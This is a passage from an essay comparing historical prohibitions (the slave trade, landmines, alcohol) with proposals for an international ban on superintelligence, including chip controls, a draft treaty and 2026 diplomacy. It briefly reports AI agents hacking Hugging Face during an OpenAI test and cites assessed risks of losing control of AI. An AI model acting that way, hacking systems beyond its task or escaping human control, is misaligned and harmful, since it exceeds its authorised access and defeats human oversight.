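Ethan Nadelmann's *Global Prohibition Regimes* (1990) identifies five stages in the international spread of prohibitions on practices such as piracy, slavery, drugs and the killing of whales and elephants. At first, most societies accept the activity, and governments often take part in it. Moral entrepreneurs, religious groups and legal scholars then redefine it as evil, and governments become embarrassed to be involved. Next, supporters press every state to make it a crime, using diplomacy, payments, propaganda and sometimes force. If they succeed, much of the world adopts criminal laws and police action against the activity, backed by treaties. In the last stage, the activity survives only on a small scale and in remote places.

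Finnemore and Sikkink's later life cycle ends when people take a norm for granted, whereas Nadelmann's ends when the conduct is rare. Few prohibitions reach Nadelmann's final stage. He argues that laws work poorly against activities that need little money or skill, are easy to hide and have many willing customers. The ban on drugs therefore remains at the stage of laws and police action, while piracy, which needs ships and safe harbours, became rare once governments stopped protecting it.

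### The ban on land mines

The campaign against anti-personnel mines is the best modern example of campaigners getting states to adopt a prohibition without a great power's backing. Six organisations founded the International Campaign to Ban Landmines in 1992. Governments first discussed mines in a United Nations forum where every state had to agree, so countries that wanted to keep their mines were able to block a ban.

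Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026) describes how Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, secured a ban on landmines without the governments that opposed one. In October 1996, at the end of a conference of 50 states in Ottawa, he invited governments to return in fourteen months to sign a complete ban. Only governments that wanted one needed to come. The United States joined the talks late and asked for an exception for Korea and a delay of nine years. The other governments refused, and the United States withdrew. In December 1997, 122 countries signed the Mine Ban Treaty.

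Petrova (2019), in *Naming and Praising in Humanitarian Norm Development*, argues that opposition from the United States, Russia and China helped the bans on land mines and, in 2008, cluster munitions. Most scholars had assumed that a norm either needs great powers' support or succeeds despite their opposition. With the great powers opposed, smaller states could gain standing by taking the lead. Campaigners encouraged them with public praise, whereas the usual account emphasises shaming states that lag behind. Support therefore began to snowball earlier than Finnemore and Sikkink's model predicts.

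This explains Canada's behaviour well. But Petrova dates each state's support from its first statement or policy in favour of a full ban, and a statement is easy to make, particularly for a country that does not rely on mines. Enthusiasm among such countries is weaker evidence about countries that do rely on them.

The members' record since signing is more impressive. ICBL-CMC's *Landmine Monitor 2025* (2025), the campaign's own annual survey, reports that 94 of them have finished destroying their stockpiles, more than 55 million mines in total.

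The treaty also seems to have restrained the United States, though it never joined. *Entrapping Gulliver*, by the political scientist Adam Bower, traces how campaigners and sympathetic politicians kept pointing out the gap between American officials' humanitarian language and their policy. Successive governments made concessions, and in 2014 the Obama administration adopted almost all of the ban. *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* (Abramson 2026) reports that the United States had used the banned mines only once since the treaty, in Afghanistan in 2002, and had produced no new ones. However, the United States had already stopped exporting mines in 1992, before the treaty, and it had other weapons that could do the same job.

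The restraint was easy to reverse. President Biden sent anti-personnel mines to Ukraine in late 2024, and in December 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered a policy that lets commanders use them anywhere in the world. Other non-members never showed much restraint. Myanmar's army has laid mines every year since the survey began in 1999, and Russia has used them extensively in Ukraine since 2022.

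Russia's invasion has also driven members out of the treaty. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left on December 27, 2025, Finland on January 10, 2026, and Poland on February 20. These were the treaty's first withdrawals, according to MAG's *2026 Landmine Monitor out now* (2026). Finland, Lithuania and Poland plan to manufacture mines again. Ukraine announced in July 2025 that it was suspending the treaty for the rest of the war, although the treaty does not allow suspension. New members have joined too, and the total is 162 members, according to ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026).

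The military evidence doesn't clearly show that states keep such a promise only until they need the weapon. Latvia's armed forces advised against leaving in January 2024, and Estonia's commander told a parliamentary committee that December that the country could defend itself without leaving. Finland's military had said in 2022 that it did not regard the mines as a critical capability. Their governments left anyway, and the remaining members responded mildly. They expressed "regret" in their joint report in December 2025, and New Zealand, speaking for several others, complained that the wording was too weak. Governments that left the treaty in 2025 evidently did not expect serious consequences.

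### Why most campaigns fail

Historians and political scientists focus mostly on successful campaigns, which makes campaigning look more effective than it is. Bloomfield (2015), in *Norm antipreneurs and theorising resistance to normative change*, argues that this bias is widespread in research on norms. He calls people who defend an existing rule "antipreneurs" and argues that they have large tactical and strategic advantages when the rule is well established.

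The campaigns against the slave trade and land mines show the advantages of defending an existing rule. Campaigners must win at every step, so their opponents can stop them by blocking just one. The House of Lords could stop abolition by asking for more evidence, and any government could stop a mine ban in a forum that required every government's consent. Defenders can also leave the burden of proof to campaigners, because people know the effects of the existing rule but are uncertain about those of a new one.

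Opponents of a prohibition can also appeal to moral principles. Bloomfield describes a campaign to write labour standards into international rules, which activists presented as protection for vulnerable workers in poor countries. Opponents, mainly from those countries, called the campaign imperialism and disguised protectionism, and they largely won.

Strategy can overcome some of these disadvantages. In *How not to stop the killer robots*, Rosert and Sauer compare the campaign against weapons that select and attack targets by themselves with the successful campaigns against land mines and blinding lasers. They conclude that the campaign against autonomous weapons has chosen its strategies poorly. They may be right, but two successes are not enough to identify what works, because failed campaigns may have used the same methods. Bloomfield notes that few people have studied failed campaigns.

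Many causes fail before any government has to resist them. For *"Lost" Causes* (2014), the political scientist Charli Carpenter used interviews and focus groups with advocacy workers to study how their organisations choose issues. Carpenter finds that a few large organisations, such as Human Rights Watch and the International Committee of the Red Cross, act as gatekeepers. Smaller groups and governments look to them to see which problems are serious. The gatekeepers consider how much harm a problem does, but also whether it fits their mandate, who else is promoting it and whether taking it up would embarrass their partners. Children born of wartime rape, for instance, received little attention because organisations working on sexual violence focused on the mothers.

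The killer robots campaign shows how a gatekeeper can help a cause gain support. A small group of academics had been calling for limits on such weapons since 2009, with little response. Human Rights Watch published a report on the weapons in November 2012, and an international coalition launched within six months. The Quakers had faced a similar problem in 1783 and got around it by recruiting respectable Anglicans.

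### Alcohol prohibition

Campaigners can also win a law and then lose it. The American movement against alcohol used many of the abolitionists' methods, including church networks, pledges, petitions and harrowing stories about drunkards' families. The Anti-Saloon League, founded in 1893, supported any candidate who would vote for prohibition, regardless of his party or his own drinking, and could swing close races. The First World War helped the movement by making German-American brewers unpopular. The Eighteenth Amendment, which banned making, selling and transporting alcoholic drinks, took effect in January 1920, and all but two of the 48 states eventually ratified it.

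Writing Prohibition into the Constitution gave its supporters the defenders' advantage. Repeal needed two-thirds of each house of Congress and three-quarters of the states, and no amendment had ever been repealed. Repeal still came in December 1933, less than fourteen years after Prohibition took effect.

The law reduced drinking. The economists Jeffrey Miron and Jeffrey Zwiebel estimated in 1991 that consumption fell at first to about 30 percent of its earlier level, then recovered to 60 or 70 percent within several years. But the League had won over legislators without convincing most drinkers that a glass of beer was wrong. Smuggling and bribery spread, and juries in some cities would not convict. In 1929 Pauline Sabin, a leading Republican, founded a women's organisation for repeal that soon claimed more than a million members. This was a serious blow because women had been prominent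 in the campaign for prohibition. The Depression then made the loss of jobs and tax revenue harder to defend.

Stephen's bill of 1806 had also passed through clever parliamentary tactics, but hundreds of thousands of people had already petitioned against the slave trade. The bill required only a small number of merchants and shipowners to change their business. Prohibition required tens of millions of Americans to give up something they enjoyed, and many of them saw no victim in drinking.

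The rule did not hold abroad either. Russia, Norway, Finland and Iceland all banned some or all alcoholic drinks during or soon after the war, and each had dropped most of its ban by 1935. About 70 percent of Finnish voters rejected theirs in a 1931 referendum. Iceland made wine legal again in 1922, after Spain threatened to stop buying Icelandic salt cod unless Iceland bought Spanish wine.

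## The view that prohibitions spread when obeying becomes cheap

America's ban on alcohol failed partly because it was so hard for so many people to obey. Some people generalize from cases like this that moral change depends mainly on how hard a prohibition is to obey. They argue that societies condemn a practice once they no longer need it, and that moral arguments, however old and sincere, have little effect before then.

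Bossen and Gates argue that mothers stopped binding their daughters' feet when factory yarn made the girls' handwork worthless. Nintil's *Why values change*, a short catalogue of theories, includes a general version of this view, in which new technology changes what a person gains or loses by each choice, and values change as a result. It also notes that such theories are hard to test because technology, wealth and liberal values tend to go together, so any one of them can seem to explain the others.

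To test the theory, historians need to know what a practice was worth before it was banned, because afterward it is easy to say that the practice can't have been worth much. They have good figures for British slavery, so much of the argument has been about Britain.

### Williams on slavery and capitalism

Eric Williams, a historian who later became prime minister of Trinidad and Tobago, made the classic case for this view in *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944). The historian David Brion Davis, reviewing the debate in The New York Review of Books in 1988, divides Williams's argument into two claims. The first is that the slave trade and the plantations supplied much of the capital for Britain's Industrial Revolution. The second is that the plantations then became a burden, as American independence began an irreversible decline in the British Caribbean and Britain turned from protected colonial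 trade towards free trade.

British law gave colonial sugar a protected market at home. Williams argued that only this protection kept the planters in business, given their worn-out soil, heavy debts and inefficient labour, and that it led them to grow more sugar than Britain could use. "Overproduction in 1807 demanded abolition," he wrote. Manufacturers wanted customers outside the empire and cheap food for their workers. Williams therefore treated the end of the slave trade in 1807, of slavery in 1833 and of the special sugar duties in 1846 as three attacks on one monopoly.

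Williams called the abolitionists a "brilliant band", admired their propaganda, and did not think they were frauds. He wanted to explain why Parliament gave way when it did, after rejecting the same arguments for years.

Denmark fits his approach well. In 1792, well before Britain acted, the Danish government decided to end its slave trade from 1803. The trade hardly mattered to the Danish economy, and the forts in Africa were expensive. Ministers also expected Britain and France to abolish their own trades soon and then put pressure on smaller countries. The finance minister behind the decision was the largest slave owner in the Danish West Indies, and the ten-year delay gave planters time to buy more people.

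### Was the slave economy declining?

The historian Seymour Drescher attacked Williams's second claim in *Econocide* (1977), whose title means economic suicide. He used overseas trade statistics, as Williams had, and found that British trade with the West Indies grew sharply from the early 1780s to the end of the century. The West Indies' share of British overseas trade peaked in the early 1800s and began its long fall only after Parliament cut off the supply of captives.

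According to Kaufmann and Pape's *Explaining Costly International Moral Action* (1999), British ships carried 52 percent of the captives taken across the Atlantic between 1791 and 1805, and British colonies grew 55 percent of the world's sugar in 1805–6. Both shares were rising. Britain had also just acquired Trinidad and Demerara, which had rich, unplanted land. In the thirty-five years after Britain banned the slave trade, sugar production in the British West Indies fell by nearly a quarter, while production in competing slave economies more than tripled.

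Davis points out that Drescher's account leaves a puzzle, because many people at the time believed that the West Indies were in decline. They may have been thinking of older colonies such as Barbados, where the soil was poorer, and missed the growth elsewhere. Ryden (2003), in *Does Decline Make Sense?*, reopened the question of whether the sugar industry's troubles affected the vote of 1807. There was certainly a glut at the time. Sugar prices had collapsed in 1799, and in 1807 planters told a Commons committee that they were selling at a loss.

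A glut could have made it easier to stop importing captives, but it caused only a temporary slump in a growing business, and Williams's argument depends on a lasting decline. Planters also fought the ban to the end, which would be odd if new captives were no longer valuable to them.

The timing also contradicts a popular version of the cost argument, which holds that machines replaced slaves. Machines did not take over the cotton harvest in the American South until after the Second World War. Industry made slaves more valuable by creating millions of customers for the goods they produced. British cotton imports quadrupled between 1785 and 1805, and the mills kept using mostly slave-grown cotton until the American Civil War.

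### What slavery contributed to British growth

Williams's first claim has held up better. *Slavery and the British Industrial Revolution* (Heblich, Redding and Voth, 2023) tested it by comparing places within Britain. Records of the compensation that Parliament paid in the 1830s show who owned slaves and where the owners lived. But some places may have invested in slavery because they were already rich, so the test needed a source of wealth from slavery that depended on luck.

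Weather affected which traders stayed in the slave trade. Bad winds lengthened voyages, and more captives died as water ran out and disease spread. Traders who lost money this way were more likely to leave the business. Places whose slave-trading families had been luckier with the weather held more slave wealth by 1833. They also had more cotton mills and fewer people working in farming, although they had looked much like other places before England entered the slave trade in the 1560s.

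Heblich and colleagues use a model of the whole economy to estimate that slavery wealth raised Britain's national income by 3.5 percent, about a decade of growth at the time. It raised income by more than 40 percent in the places most involved. The local comparison is stronger evidence than the national total, which depends on the model. Earlier economists reached very different answers, partly because they counted different things. Profits from the slave trade alone were about 0.5 percent of national income, while the profits of slaveholding were, by one estimate, ten times that.

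These results can't support Williams's second claim. Money that slave owners had already put into cotton mills would have stayed there after abolition, so we can't infer from its size whether Britain still needed the colonies in 1807.

Wealth by itself also doesn't seem to turn people against slavery. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Christopher Leslie Brown rejects that idea outright, because the wealthiest nations of eighteenth-century Europe were deeply committed to slavery. If he had to make an economic argument, he would look at people who were rich enough to take part in politics but not rich enough to own slaves. They had little to lose from abolition, and many resented slave owners' power.

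The historian David Eltis offers another way to keep part of Williams's argument. In the early eighteenth century, respected writers such as Bishop Berkeley recommended enslaving beggars to make them work. By the end of the century, British workers were willing to work for wages so that they could buy sugar, tobacco and cotton cloth, and employers had less need of force. Forced labour abroad then began to look wrong and wasteful. This helps explain why manufacturers signed petitions against slavery, though many of them still depended on cotton that slaves grew in another country.

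### What the campaign cost Britain

Kaufmann and Pape call Britain's effort against the slave trade the most expensive international moral action in modern history. They estimate it cost about 1.8 percent of national income a year from 1808 to 1867. This includes both what Britain spent and what it would have earned by keeping the slave trade and slavery.

| What Britain paid or gave up | Average share of national income per year (percent) |
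|---|---|
| Carrying captives and supplying slave traders | 0.55 |
| Sales lost in the British Caribbean | 0.54 |
| Extra that Britons paid for sugar | 0.24 |
| Income from shipping sugar | 0.23 |
| Sales lost in West Africa | 0.17 |
| Compensation to slave owners | 0.09 |
| Customs revenue | 0.08 |
| Navy, diplomacy and courts | 0.05 |

The rows add up to 1.95 percent, but Kaufmann and Pape print a total of 1.78. They also estimate that about 5,000 Britons died, mostly of disease. That figure includes soldiers in West African garrisons and court officials in Sierra Leone. Nigel Biggar (2024), who defends the navy's record, counts more than 2,000 deaths among sailors alone.

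The figure is now part of a public dispute. Campaigners for a memorial to the West Africa Squadron, the ships that hunted slavers, have said that the squadron took 2 percent of Britain's GDP and half the naval budget. The historian Alan Lester objects that only the last row, 0.05 percent, relates to the squadron, and that most of the other rows are money Britons would have made from slavery. According to Eltis, the whole effort against the slave trade used about 15 percent of the navy's active warships and nearly 10 percent of its men at its peak in the 1840s.

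Lester is right about the squadron. But income that a country gives up is a real part of the cost of obeying a prohibition, and usually the largest part. (The same would be true of a country that gave up advanced AI.)

More seriously, the estimate probably overstates the loss. A shipowner who could no longer carry captives could carry something else, so the country lost only the difference in earnings. Compensation moved money from British taxpayers to slave owners, many of whom lived in Britain. But even a third of the estimate would be more than twice the 0.23 percent of national income that rich countries gave in untied foreign aid between 1975 and 1996.

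Britons also did not agree in advance to the full cost of abolition. Abolitionists had promised that other countries would soon follow and that free workers would produce sugar as cheaply as slaves. Some supporters did foresee a cost, such as the 769 Sheffield cutlers who told Parliament in 1789 that they wanted the slave trade ended even though they expected to lose exports to Africa. By the 1840s it was clear that sugar grown by free workers was more expensive, and keeping out cheaper foreign sugar was costing British consumers at least £5 million a year.

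### Why Britain kept paying

Kaufmann and Pape credit British party politics for this persistence. The movement's core supporters were Dissenters, Protestants outside the Church of England, who believed that God punished nations for their sins. They saw slavery as part of the same corruption as the aristocracy and the established church, which barred them from universities and many public offices. To them, ending slavery was part of saving England, and losing some trade seemed unimportant by comparison.

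Dissenters were a small part of the population, but after the Reform Act of 1832 they had about 21 percent of the votes. The gap between the two main parties was never more than 16 percent in the elections from 1835 to 1857, so a government that gave up on suppressing the slave trade risked losing power. In 1841 the Whig government proposed to let in slave-grown sugar on equal terms, and fell after thirty-three of its own members deserted it.

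Kaufmann and Pape call such an alliance a "saintly logroll". In an ordinary logroll, politicians trade votes on each other's favourite issues. The abolitionists would not compromise on slavery and agreed on little else, so they had nothing to trade. Politicians supported them anyway, because doing so made the politicians look responsive and principled. For conservatives before 1832, abolishing the slave trade was also an easier concession than reforming Parliament, since most of the losses fell overseas. The burden of the prohibition mattered here too, specifically the political burden on the people in charge.

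Kaufmann and Pape find that foreign persuasion did almost nothing to advance the abolition of slavery. American Quakers influenced some early British writers, but links with French radicals set the British movement back by about ten years. British encouragement embarrassed French abolitionists, who could not admit that France was behind England. France freed its slaves in the revolution of 1848 without a strong campaign at home. Kaufmann and Pape suspect that help from other countries can weaken a government's resolve, because the government starts to ask whether it is doing more than its share.

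They concede that a theory drawn from one case can't also be tested on it. Gwee and Tan provide independent support with their study of the votes in Parliament on whether to end the costly patrols. Marginal Revolution reports that they found ideology was the main reason members supported the patrols. This is evidence against economic self-interest as the motive, but it's hard to tell whether members voted from conviction or from fear of religious constituents.

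Even the abolitionists lost when British households had to pay more for sugar. In 1846 Parliament decided to end the special duties on foreign sugar. Demand for slaves rose in Cuba and Brazil, and by the late 1840s ships were taking more than 78,000 captives a year from West Africa.

### Lowering the price on purpose

Legislators who wanted to end slavery often tried to reduce what abolition would cost slave owners. In 1833, Parliament granted the owners £20 million, about 40 percent of the government's annual revenue, and officials expected the payment to require a 4 percent rise in taxes for ten years. Most abolitionists opposed the payment because they denied that anyone could own a person. Parliament approved it because many of its members were wealthy men who feared any precedent for taking property.

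The commissioners who distributed the money valued the slaves at about £45 million, so the cash covered less than half of that. Parliament intended apprenticeship to make up much of the rest. The people the act nominally freed received no compensation.

Other governments avoided paying by freeing only the next generation. Pennsylvania's law of 1780 freed no living slave. Children born afterwards had to serve their mothers' owners until they were 28, by which time most had repaid the cost of raising them. The economic historians Robert Fogel and Stanley Engerman calculated in 1974 that such laws cost Northern slave owners very little and put nearly all the burden on the slaves. Some owners made more money by selling people to the South before the law could free them.

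Brazil's law of 1871 worked similarly. When a slave's child turned eight, the owner could take a government payment or keep the child's labour until the age of 21, and nearly all owners chose the labour. The law still made slavery shrink, from about 1.5 million slaves in 1872 to about 720,000 in 1887, by which time many were running away. In 1888 the government freed the rest without paying their owners.

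### The American Civil War

Nobody found a price at which the American South would accept abolition. The country's four million slaves were worth roughly $3 billion in 1860, almost fifty times what the federal government spent that year. Slave prices rose through the 1850s, so the owners had no economic reason to expect slavery to fade.

American slaveholders also had far more political power than the West Indian planters, who had fewer than twenty firm supporters in the Commons in 1833. Kaufmann and Pape point out that abolition in the United States required a constitutional amendment, which three-quarters of the states had to approve, when nearly half the states allowed slavery.

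The American Civil War killed around 700,000 soldiers. The economists Claudia Goldin and Frank Lewis estimated its direct cost at about $6.6 billion in 1860 dollars, more than twice what it would have cost to buy every slave's freedom. But nobody in 1860 could choose between these two costs, because Southern leaders did not want to sell and both sides expected a short war.

The North did not go to war to free the slaves, so the death toll doesn't measure how much Northerners would have sacrificed for abolition. Once the fighting had started, emancipation helped the North by taking workers away from the Confederacy and bringing about 180,000 Black soldiers into the Union army. The view that prohibitions spread when obeying them requires less sacrifice explains this change of policy fairly well, but it explains little about why so many Northerners objected to slavery in the first place.

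### Where and when prohibitions take hold

Williams was probably wrong that Britain gave up slavery because it was no longer profitable. A prohibition can succeed while obeying it is still expensive, at least if the people who bear most of the cost are few or far away and the prohibition's supporters can decide elections.

The cost of obeying is a better guide to which places act first. In the northern United States, Pennsylvania, Connecticut and Rhode Island passed gradual emancipation laws between 1780 and 1784, when slaves were a small part of their populations. New York and New Jersey, where about 6 percent of people were still enslaved in 1790, waited until 1799 and 1804, although people there had heard much the same sermons and talk of liberty.

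However, a low price is not enough to make people accept a prohibition. Delaware had fewer than 1,800 slaves in 1860. Abraham Lincoln offered to have the federal government buy their freedom, and calculated in March 1862 that this would cost less than half a day of the war at $400 per slave. Delaware's legislators would not agree. In February 1865 they also rejected the Thirteenth Amendment, which abolished slavery throughout the country that December. Delaware did not ratify it until 1901.

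## Whether powerful states could impose a ban on dangerous AI

Delaware's legislators refused to end slavery, so the rest of the United States ended it there through the Thirteenth Amendment. A worldwide ban on dangerous AI might also have to be imposed on countries that refuse it, since one country that kept building could undo everyone else's restraint. No world government exists to overrule that country, so stronger states would have to do it, as Britain did in 1850 when it used its navy to press Brazil to stop importing slaves.

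### Who could play Britain's part

Britain had an advantage over Brazil that no country has over the United States or China, the two leading AI powers. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If both countries stopped but everyone else continued, the next competitor would probably need a couple of years to catch up. A ban would therefore have to include both countries and also apply to everyone else.

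Neither can coerce the other as Palmerston coerced Brazil, because both have nuclear weapons. A closer parallel is Britain's long failure to make the United States accept searches of American ships. But the two powers could together impose a ban on other countries, as Britain did with the slave trade. They would first have to stop building the most advanced AI themselves, which neither has done.

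Some Americans have proposed that the US government instead race to build advanced AI first and then use it to control AI development everywhere. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) calls this a US National Project and rates its risks of war and of losing control of the AI as high. Barnett and Scher, like Scher's other co-authors, work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that expects superintelligence to cause human extinction if anyone builds it soon, so they were unlikely to favour a race. Even so, the plan has an obvious problem as a way to spread a prohibition, because the United States would be demanding that others give up what it was doing as fast as it could.

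### Chips, markets and threats

Powerful states could best enforce a ban by controlling the supply of AI chips. Companies train frontier models on thousands of specialised chips, and very few firms can make them. Scher and colleagues report that Nvidia designs the vast majority of these chips, that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90 percent of the most advanced processors, and that two or three companies dominate the special memory the chips need. One Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that print the finest circuits. China has its own emerging supply chain, but it is hard to copy the entire existing chain in secret.

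American export controls have already limited other countries' access to these chips. Chesterman (2026), in *Architecture Without an Architect?*, takes this as proof that states still have power over AI companies, but also gives an example of how easily they abandon it. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that also restricted exports of the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) of some advanced models. The next administration kept controls on chips but declined to enforce the rule and moved to rescind it. A ban that depended on American export policy could likewise disappear after an election.

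AI chips do have the advantage of needing replacement after a few years, so a country that relied on foreign suppliers would soon need more. Diplomatic recognition stopped working as leverage once Brazil had it, as did League membership once Ethiopia had joined.

Smuggling weakens this leverage. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate hearing on December 3, 2026 that he now believes smugglers are moving computers containing Nvidia chips, though he said Nvidia had complied with export controls (PBS News, *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony*, 2026). Leaks matter more for a chip embargo than they did for the navy's campaign against the slave trade. The navy spared the people on each slave ship it caught, even though most ships got through, but an embargo that stops most shipments may achieve nothing if enough chips arrive for one large training run.

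Countries without chip factories can still close their markets. Aguirre (2026), in *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, urges every country to shut out AI companies that cannot meet basic safety requirements. Trade threats can change a country's laws, as Spain's threat against Icelandic cod did. But a ban on superintelligence has to stop companies from building it. Closed markets only punish sales, so a company could still build a dangerous model for its own use and sell older ones abroad.

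Economic sanctions have a mixed record against governments that badly want a weapon. Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in 2015 in return for relief from most UN sanctions. North Korea left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, tested a bomb in 2006 and has kept its weapons despite sanctions ever since.

Finally, states could restrain each other's AI projects by force. Barnett and Scher describe a situation in which each government slows its AI projects because it expects rivals to sabotage them, an idea that Dan Hendrycks and colleagues called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. This requires neither a treaty nor a shared belief that building superintelligence is wrong. However, the projects would have to be secure enough to prevent theft by terrorists while remaining open to monitoring and sabotage by foreign governments, which is an unusual level of security to aim for. Barnett and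 Scher rate the risk of war as high in this situation too.

Governments have used force against nuclear programmes. The United States and Israel reportedly used a computer worm called Stuxnet to wreck Iranian centrifuges in 2010, and both bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. Attacking a data centre in Texas or Inner Mongolia would be far more dangerous, because the United States and China could retaliate with nuclear weapons, which Iran did not have.

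### The draft agreement of November 2025

Scher and colleagues include most of these measures in a complete draft treaty. Article I commits members not to develop superintelligence and to prevent anyone in their territory from doing so. Article II defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody could safely test whether an AI meets that definition, so the draft treats any unauthorised training above its limits as an attempt to build superintelligence.

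Article IV limits the number of floating-point operations, the arithmetic steps a computer performs, used to train a model. Scher and colleagues would rather have limited what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training. The draft bans any training run of more than 10^24 operations, a low limit given that the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, took about three times as many. People could keep using existing models but could not train them further with more than 10^23 operations. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need advance written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors, and either country's inspectors could refuse. Smaller runs would need no permission, and larger ones could get exemptions for purposes such as medicine or self-driving cars.

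Article V would require anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, to keep it in a declared facility open to inspection. Members would have 120 days to find and register all such equipment. Sixteen chips running at half their top speed need about a week to perform 10^22 operations and two years to perform 10^24, so an owner below the registration threshold could not easily break the ban.

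Limits on computation alone would soon stop working, because researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed falls by a factor of three each year. After four years, a training run at the legal limit could produce a model that would take 81 times as much computation to train today. Article VIII therefore restricts research that would make general-purpose AI more capable or cheaper to train, and research into better AI chips. This is probably the hardest part for a free society to accept, and Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea.

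An Executive Council, initially just the United States and China, would run the agreement. It would appoint the head of a technical body that tracks chips and approves training methods, and each council member could veto that body's decisions. Other countries could propose amendments, but only the council could adopt them. Many governments would resent this. Chesterman cites a 2024 UN finding that a hundred countries were party to none of the seven main international AI initiatives, while only the rich democracies of the G7 were party to all of them.

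The two leading members would also check each other through inspectors and their own intelligence services. If one suspected a secret project, it could ask for a surprise inspection, and the suspected country would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours of the council's approval. But the current draft requires the council to approve inspections by consensus, so either power could veto an inspection of its own sites. In that case, which matters most, its rival would have to rely on spies and whistleblowers.

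Non-members would face much harsher treatment. Under Article VI, members would have to refuse them AI chips and chipmaking equipment in almost all cases. Under Article XII, any member with credible evidence that a country was trying to build superintelligence could sabotage that country's computers, seize its chips or bomb its data centres. Members would normally have to try sanctions and the UN Security Council first, and they could not use an attack to take territory or change a government. Other members would promise not to retaliate. A member could leave with twelve months' notice, but it would have to give up or disable its large chip clusters, and Article XII would still apply to it.

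The draft goes further than Britain's Aberdeen Act because it would let members attack countries that had never agreed to any ban. Scher and colleagues argue that stating this power openly would deter violations and make force harder to misuse. But stating it openly could also persuade a suspicious government not to join and to hide its data centres.

Scher and colleagues designed their draft agreement to control training because the AI models of 2025 did not seem capable enough to speed up the creation of superintelligence. They warned that once models could do much of AI research, governments would also have to control how people used existing models, which would require more intrusive monitoring. Models now do more of that research, so an agreement signed in 2027 would have to go further than the draft.

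### What governments did in 2026

Governments discussed controlling advanced AI more in September 2026 than ever before, but agreed to very little that would bind them. The UN General Assembly opened that month after AI agents hacked the company Hugging Face during an OpenAI test. In Aguirre's account of the week, a UN scientific panel warned on Monday, September 21, that current safeguards were "unravelling". On Tuesday, Secretary-General António Guterres called for "responsible pacing" of AI, and President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern it. On Wednesday, three AI company leaders asked the Security Council for international cooperation. Singapore also proposed a UN convention on AI safety, according to a headline in The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).

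Finland and Norway led a joint declaration that Monday, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). Aguirre counts 22 countries behind it, but the text Finland's president published has 22 signatures from 20 countries, because two signatories are Finnish and one is the president of the European Commission. The leaders declared that AI "must remain under human direction, oversight and control." They asked companies for mandatory testing before they deploy models, and asked UN members to explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI crosses certain levels of capability.

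The declaration does not ban anything. The Netherlands, where ASML is based, signed it, as did Germany and Canada. The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and South Korea did not. A group like this can start a norm, but its members could not stop frontier AI development by giving it up themselves. Dutch control of ASML's exports is the closest any of them comes to a veto.

A week later Trump chose self-regulation. On September 29, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page White House accord that he called "morally binding" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). It provides for outside evaluators and independent board oversight, and refers vaguely to future laws. According to The Straits Times, the companies agreed to let independent auditors assess whether their systems work as intended, and to try to keep their AI from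 hacking other systems. The accord is voluntary and lets the companies keep building whatever they were already building, though a promise can carry moral weight without a legal penalty.

On September 23, Senator Bernie Sanders unveiled a bill to ban superintelligence permanently and create a cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence, according to *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026). Passing it would give the United States a domestic ban that it could ask other countries to copy, as Britain had by 1807 with its ban on the slave trade. No AI power has such a ban now.

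The main proposals before Congress in early December were milder. *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), in the publication Transformer, describes three, none of which is law. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, comes closest to a halt because it would let the government limit how fast AI capabilities grow. It has one Republican backer, and most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

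China has presented itself as a supporter of international AI governance. In November 2024 President Xi Jinping agreed with President Biden that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and in July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a world organisation for cooperation on AI. These initiatives concern military risk, common rules and access to the technology, but do not commit China to stop developing dangerous AI.

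Xi visited Washington the same week as the UN debate. *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026), from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, reports that China and the United States agreed to exchange views on AI's risks and benefits, with the next round in November, and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the White House's name for the talks, "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", which is misleading because Trump uses "super intelligence" for all AI. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that, according to the White House, both leaders had agreed on the new term, but the Chinese announcement kept the old one.

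In announcing the talks, neither government promised to limit what it builds. Still, a channel for AI incidents requires each side to accept that AI accidents can concern both. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in June 1963 and signed their first nuclear test ban less than two months later. The missile crisis of 1962 had already frightened both governments, so the hotline probably reflected their readiness to negotiate more than it caused it.

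### The test in Geneva

Diplomats have spent more than a decade trying to restrict one military use of AI, the autonomous weapons opposed by the killer robots campaign. A UN expert called for a moratorium in 2013, and members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons began discussing the subject the next year. Chesterman observes that governments tended to become less willing to accept even non-binding limits as they became more able to deploy such weapons.

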